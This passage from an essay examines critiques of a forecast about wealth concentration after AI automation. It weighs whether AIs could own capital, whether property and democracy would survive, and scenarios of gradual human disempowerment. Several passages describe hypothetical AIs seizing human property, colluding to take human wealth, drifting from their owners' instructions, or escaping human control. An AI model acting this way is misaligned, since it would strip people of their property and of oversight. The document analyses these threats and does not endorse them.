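If all the premises hold, he says, it very obviously follows that the Gini coefficient approaches one and the most patient investors end up owning galaxies. But he doesn't believe in the world the premises describe. He thinks AIs would dominate it and that it wouldn't last long. Even if people solved every technical problem, including how to make AIs do what their developers intend, he sees no path to it. Thompson, whom he quotes, also found it odd that AI could become so capable and still obey humans and the property laws of 2025, and thought it more realistic that people would lose control of such an AI.

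Kulveit puts the chance that the essay's unstated assumptions hold at around one in a hundred. Four independent premises would give that result if each had slightly less than a one in three chance of being true. But these premises aren't independent, because if AIs reliably served their owners, humanity would be more likely to survive, keep its capital, invest well and have its property respected. Multiplying separate probabilities therefore understates how likely the essay's world is.

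Mowshowitz also overstates how much Trammell and Patel hide. They discuss at some length whether democracy would last, and they warn against assuming that it will. They also say that future entrepreneurs will be "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". They therefore explicitly assume that humans will own AI, though they never defend this assumption.

### AI systems as owners

People who own AI systems collect whatever the systems earn, but if the systems could own property, they could keep and reinvest some of those earnings. Mowshowitz expects the best returns to go to AIs instructed to seek them, so he thinks AIs that could own capital would end up controlling all of it. He finds it funny that Trammell and Patel see charitable trusts as a growing class of owners but don't consider AIs as owners.

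This could happen without any AI disobeying. Kulveit imagines a rich philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science. He puts AIs in charge because human trustees would be less reliable, and the foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests the income. He may change his mind later, but by then no living person receives the income or can influence how the foundation uses it.

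Trammell and Patel expect AI to make it easier for founders to bind their heirs and foundations. They treat the resulting fortunes as belonging to families and charitable causes. If many founders restricted their money as tightly as Kulveit's philanthropist does, humanity could lose most of its wealth through a long series of legal gifts.

On his podcast in June 2026, Patel applied the argument about patient families to AIs. He expected competition to favor firms or AIs that save a great deal and always want more of some resource, such as computing power. The economy would then increasingly produce what they wanted, even if no AI ever attacked anyone. Imas said he had no reason to expect a fully autonomous AI to prefer dealing with humans.

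Suppose AIs start with 1 percent of all wealth and increase it by 18 percent a year, like the faster-growing family in the earlier examples, while human wealth grows by 9 percent a year. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 58 years and 99 percent after about 116. Humans could still become much richer as their share shrank, with nearly 150 times their initial wealth by the time AIs owned half.

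*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes a similar "dual" economy. If advanced AIs respect human property, people and AIs accumulate physical capital side by side, and the human part becomes a vanishing share of the total. Inequality among people may be relatively limited, because they still earn money from work as well as from capital. This combination is almost the reverse of Trammell and Patel's forecast.

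AIs can't legally own property today, but they might run companies that do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) calls such companies A-corps and accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources. It offers the reassurance that people would still vote and could regulate AI, and that a human owner wouldn't willingly let the AI spend the company's assets on some private goal. The second point holds only if the owner notices the spending.

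### How owners could fall behind

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren, an AI researcher who blogs under his first name, compares people in an AI economy with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. When industrialization began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been very well placed to remain dominant. Within one or two centuries, however, they were minor players at best. Kulveit relied on this essay when he told Trammell and Patel that humanity's share of capital would probably fall to about zero.

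The landowners fell behind partly because the most valuable kind of capital changed. Factories earned much more than farmland, and a family that understood farming had no particular skill at choosing factories. Buying a little of everything would have helped only partly, because most growth came from new firms. Many of those began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Beren expects new kinds of capital to emerge after advanced AI as well, perhaps including ownership of minds.

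Landowners also knew too little to charge industrialists the most they could have paid. Suppose fields rent for $100 a year, the most a farmer can pay, and an industrialist knows that a factory on one of them would earn $1,000 a year before rent. The landlord doesn't know this, so he charges the usual $100 and the industrialist keeps $900. Human investors could be in the landlord's position when they finance AIs that understand new industries better than the investors do. If those AIs could own property, they would build up capital of their own.

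Beren argues that even a 1 percent leak would eventually leave the original owners with almost nothing. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose all capital earns the same return, and AIs receive a fixed fraction of the new wealth that human-owned capital produces. Each time total wealth doubles:

new human share = old human share × (1 − leak ÷ 2)

The table assumes that wealth grows by 17 percent a year, as in the untaxed AK economy described earlier, and so doubles every 4.4 years.

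| Fraction of new wealth that leaks to AIs | Time until humans own half | Time until humans own 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 610 years | 4,060 years |
| 10% | 60 years | 400 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 71 years |

Beren thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today, which suggests the bottom row. But nearly all the rest goes to other people, such as founders and employees. The aristocracy likewise lost its position to human industrialists, so humanity as a whole lost nothing. The comparison with the aristocracy is good evidence that today's rich may not remain the richest, which weakens Trammell and Patel's claim that the richest at the moment of automation will inherit nearly everything. It is weaker evidence that people will lose out to AIs, which would need some way to keep what they gained.

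Beren's point about managers would apply even if AIs owned nothing. A company's managers know far more about it than its shareholders do, and a shareholder with a small stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them. If AIs ran those companies and worked much faster than people, shareholders might keep their legal rights but have almost no influence over what the companies did, including whether they kept paying dividends.

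The best reply, from a reader of Beren's essay on LessWrong, is that people would probably keep most of the capital if developers can build AIs that serve their owners loyally and compete well with AIs that don't. These AIs would choose investments and watch managers for their owners, so the owners would have no disadvantage in information. This would be as if aristocrats with 90 percent of the capital also had 90 percent of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Whether people keep their wealth would then depend mainly on whether developers can build such AIs.

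Other readers argued about the history. One said the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another answered that this counts only the families that remained noble and leaves out families such as the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Many of these families lost their wealth to conquest, revolution and land reform, so they are better examples of expropriation than of poor investing.

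Beren thinks people may live much better than they do now even as their share of the wealth shrinks over decades or centuries. He expects their political power on Earth will probably last longer than their economic power. To stop the decline, he would prevent the creation of AIs that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves without human control. He sees little commercial reason to build them. Some readers disagreed, because an agent that can pursue a long project by itself is worth more to an employer.

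One reader questioned whether a peaceful decline would be bad, since people might come to see advanced AIs as deserving to inherit the future, as children do. Another asked whether, in that case, he could have all of the first reader's possessions.

### Whether property would stay secure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, objects to the assumption that such an AI would care about property law. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he compares relying on property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, adds that property has not survived changes of this size in the past.

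Mowshowitz also sees some irony in Trammell and Patel assuming that property claims stay secure while recommending heavy taxes on wealth, which he calls the central "nice" case of not respecting private property. The two positions don't contradict each other, because the forecast assumes that governments don't adopt those taxes. But if voters could take most of a large fortune, it's hard to see why an army or a group of AIs couldn't do the same.

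Ownership would be hardest to enforce over the distances in Patel's note about galaxies. An order to the Andromeda galaxy would take about 2.5 million years to arrive. A commenter on a forum copy of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that the owner would have to rely on self-replicating machines to keep following their original instructions throughout that time. Engineers might make rebellion unlikely by having the machines check one another, but the commenter thought it reasonable to expect that the machines would eventually become an independent species.

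On Earth, the main argument that AIs would respect human property comes from Assadi's *The case for AI property rights*. He wants to give property to AIs so that they have something to lose if the property system collapses. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers. On the podcast AXRP (*48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, 2026), he said that the proposal covers AIs with consistent, lasting goals, and that it doesn't make sense yet for systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus. AIs with property rights could refuse work, demand wages, and own land or shares. People would no longer own the AIs but could still own land, computer hardware and companies.

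This would mean that humans no longer owned the most valuable capital in Trammell and Patel's scenario. Developers would have to train AIs that wanted to repay the cost of creating them, and Assadi thinks this would give companies a commercial reason to make AIs trustworthy. But if anyone could copy the AIs cheaply, competition would push their wages down to roughly the cost of the computing they used, and most of that money would go to whoever owned the computers.

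Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, which is worth about $1 trillion. They could change the Constitution, and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would fear being next, and would stop working and investing. As an example, he said on AXRP that after the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all of the collapse.

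Whether this fear would protect people depends partly on how much they still owned. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and AIs would lose a fraction d of their own wealth if they seized it, because trust and investment would suffer. Seizing it pays only if:

h > d × (1 − h)

Assadi's argument is strongest when people have little left to take. If people own 1 percent of all wealth, AIs lose by seizing it if the resulting damage costs them more than about 1 percent of their own wealth. If people own 10 percent, the damage would have to exceed 11 percent. If people own half, AIs gain by seizing it unless they would lose everything they own.

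Mowshowitz says that if AIs have property rights, they will end up with all the capital even if they respect what humans own. If people don't lose their wealth quickly enough, he expects AIs eventually to join together and take it, while still respecting one another's property. He says this has commonly happened to groups that had a lot of wealth but little power. But he also thinks that denying AIs property would make it very hard for them to trade and might stop the property system from working, and he doesn't offer a third option.

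The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, doubted that seizing human property would do much damage. He argued that if AIs took property only from those who produced nothing, everyone who produced something would still feel safe. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, took farms and factories from the people running them. Assadi replied that productive AIs will one day be obsolete too and will want to keep what they have saved, so they would oppose any rule that let the productive take property from the unproductive.

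Filan pointed out that this requires newer AIs to keep replacing older ones. The older AIs would have less to fear if engineers could keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well, but Filan thought this would be harder, since engineers can inspect and change an AI much more easily than a brain. AIs that feared becoming obsolete could also agree to protect every AI but no humans. Assadi thinks they would have no particular reason to exclude humans if many kinds of AI had gradually joined organizations alongside people, but that denying AIs all property would give them one.

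Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, but they rely on trade to encourage peace. They argue that under current law, people and AIs would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Many small, profitable deals could make peace more attractive.

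Trade gives AIs a reason to leave human property alone only if it is worth more to them than the property. Suppose AIs could seize human property worth $100, or leave it alone and earn $10 a year by trading with its owners. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $10 a year forever is worth $200 today, so they would rather trade. If human work became so unimportant that trade earned them only $1 a year, trade would be worth $20 and they would do better to seize the property. Higher interest rates also make trade worth less today. At 20 percent, even $10 a year is worth only $50, and Trammell and Patel expect very high interest rates after full automation.

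In the online discussion of *AI rights for human safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. The reply was that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in making something. That advantage might be worth very little after full automation, so Assadi's argument, which doesn't depend on demand for human labor, fits Trammell and Patel's scenario better.

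Assadi accepts that his proposal would fail if one AI became powerful enough to need nobody else, or if AIs cooperated so well that they no longer needed property. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. His historical examples also suggest that property is less secure when change is sudden. The British left much property in India with its owners, but in Tasmania, where two societies with vastly different technology met suddenly, colonists took everything. If AI arrived that abruptly, people couldn't count on property law to protect them.

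### Whether democracy would survive

Trammell and Patel discuss an argument that democracy spread because industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize. If AI makes workers unnecessary, they may lose their political power too, and a ruler with an obedient robot army would not need popular support to put down a revolt. One response would be to steer technology so that production always needs labor. Trammell and Patel consider this hopeless, because replacing workers becomes more profitable as wages rise.

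Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they are able to disrupt society, even if production doesn't need them. Technology may enable more people to do serious harm. Laws now forbid people to demand an income by threatening such harm, but Trammell and Patel call this a political obstacle rather than a technological one. They hope that "with some imagination" a society could give everyone enough power to demand a say, but not enough to ruin the world. They compare this to people going to the gym to stay fit after physical work disappeared.

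In a comment under the essay, Kulveit objected that threats of this kind mostly endanger people, and that a state that runs on machines has little to fear from them. He added that if the threats did work, a large, free population would be a serious danger to the state, which would then have a reason to shrink or confine that population.

The first objection applies best to a state that AIs control. Human rulers have bodies and families, so ordinary people could still threaten them. But that makes the second objection stronger, since rulers who felt threatened would want to watch everyone closely, and many voters would probably agree. Disruption is also a poor substitute for a vote, because it gives the most influence to whoever is most willing to hurt others and might leave a peaceful majority with none.

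Kulveit's larger point is that people control states in several ways at once. Officials do the state's thinking, human soldiers and police can refuse orders, and people can vote or revolt. He argues that states would depend less on people in all these ways at roughly the same time as labor's share of income fell. Governments would also lose much of the revenue they now raise by taxing wages.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and several colleagues, makes the same argument about economies and cultures. People influence these systems deliberately, through votes and purchases, and also because the systems need human work and thought. If that need disappeared, the deliberate controls would weaken too. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labor-replacing AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people and entrench those who already have power.

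Norway's government has a huge oil fund and remains democratic, so relying less on taxing citizens doesn't by itself turn a state into a dictatorship. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army. Kulveit expects states to stop needing their citizens for all of these roles at once, which has not yet happened in any country.

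Countries could decide to keep people in those jobs even if machines did them better. But on the June 2026 podcast, Trammell called the rules that reserve roles such as judge and legislator for humans "transitional". He expected political systems run by AIs to outcompete the alternatives once they were much more efficient. A country that insisted on human judges and generals might therefore keep its democracy but lose out to a country that let AIs fill those roles. That is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that democratic control should be feasible after labor loses its value.

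*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. That assumption is questionable because building advanced AI takes chip factories, power stations and an orderly society, and people losing their jobs and influence could disrupt all three while those industries still needed workers. They would have to act early, though, and Kulveit expects the time in which a revolt could succeed to be short.

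Mowshowitz thinks that if voters lost control, AIs would probably take it. If a small group of people kept power instead, he expects most such groups would share some of the wealth but wouldn't try to stop inequality from rising toward its maximum.

### How far the conditional defense goes

Trammell and Patel can reply that they asked a conditional question and deliberately set aside most of the other changes AI might bring. One of Kulveit's readers thought the essay needed only a short disclaimer that it assumes AIs do what people want and that law and markets survive.

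Kulveit disagrees, because a forecast about distribution depends on which people the AIs serve. In his example of a science foundation, the AIs do what the founder wanted but leave everyone else with nothing. In February 2026 he extended the criticism to economists in general. *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that economists tend to change one or two facts about the world and assume its basic structure stays the same, which makes most of their models of life after AGI irrelevant or misleading.

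None of these objections shows a mistake in the reasoning about saving, returns and taxes. That reasoning would matter a great deal if people kept control of their AIs. It also applies to the years before AIs could own or govern much, when people would still be choosing the rules.

But Trammell and Patel expect the condition to be met, and they advise readers who want a share of the future to start accumulating capital as early as possible. That advice is useful only if somebody still honors the readers' claims decades or centuries later. The forecast depends as much on whether people keep their property as on whether machines replace labor, but the essay cites a survey only for the second.

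If the critics are right, some of Trammell and Patel's policy proposals would work better than others. A tax on capital, unlike one on consumption, could still raise money if AIs owned most wealth and reinvested it, as long as a human government could make them pay. Broad share ownership would give people an income but little control over companies that AIs managed. Trammell and Patel also suggest extending foundations' existing spending requirement to rich individuals. Stricter limits on trusts and foundations might matter more, because they could stop founders from permanently handing their fortunes to machines.
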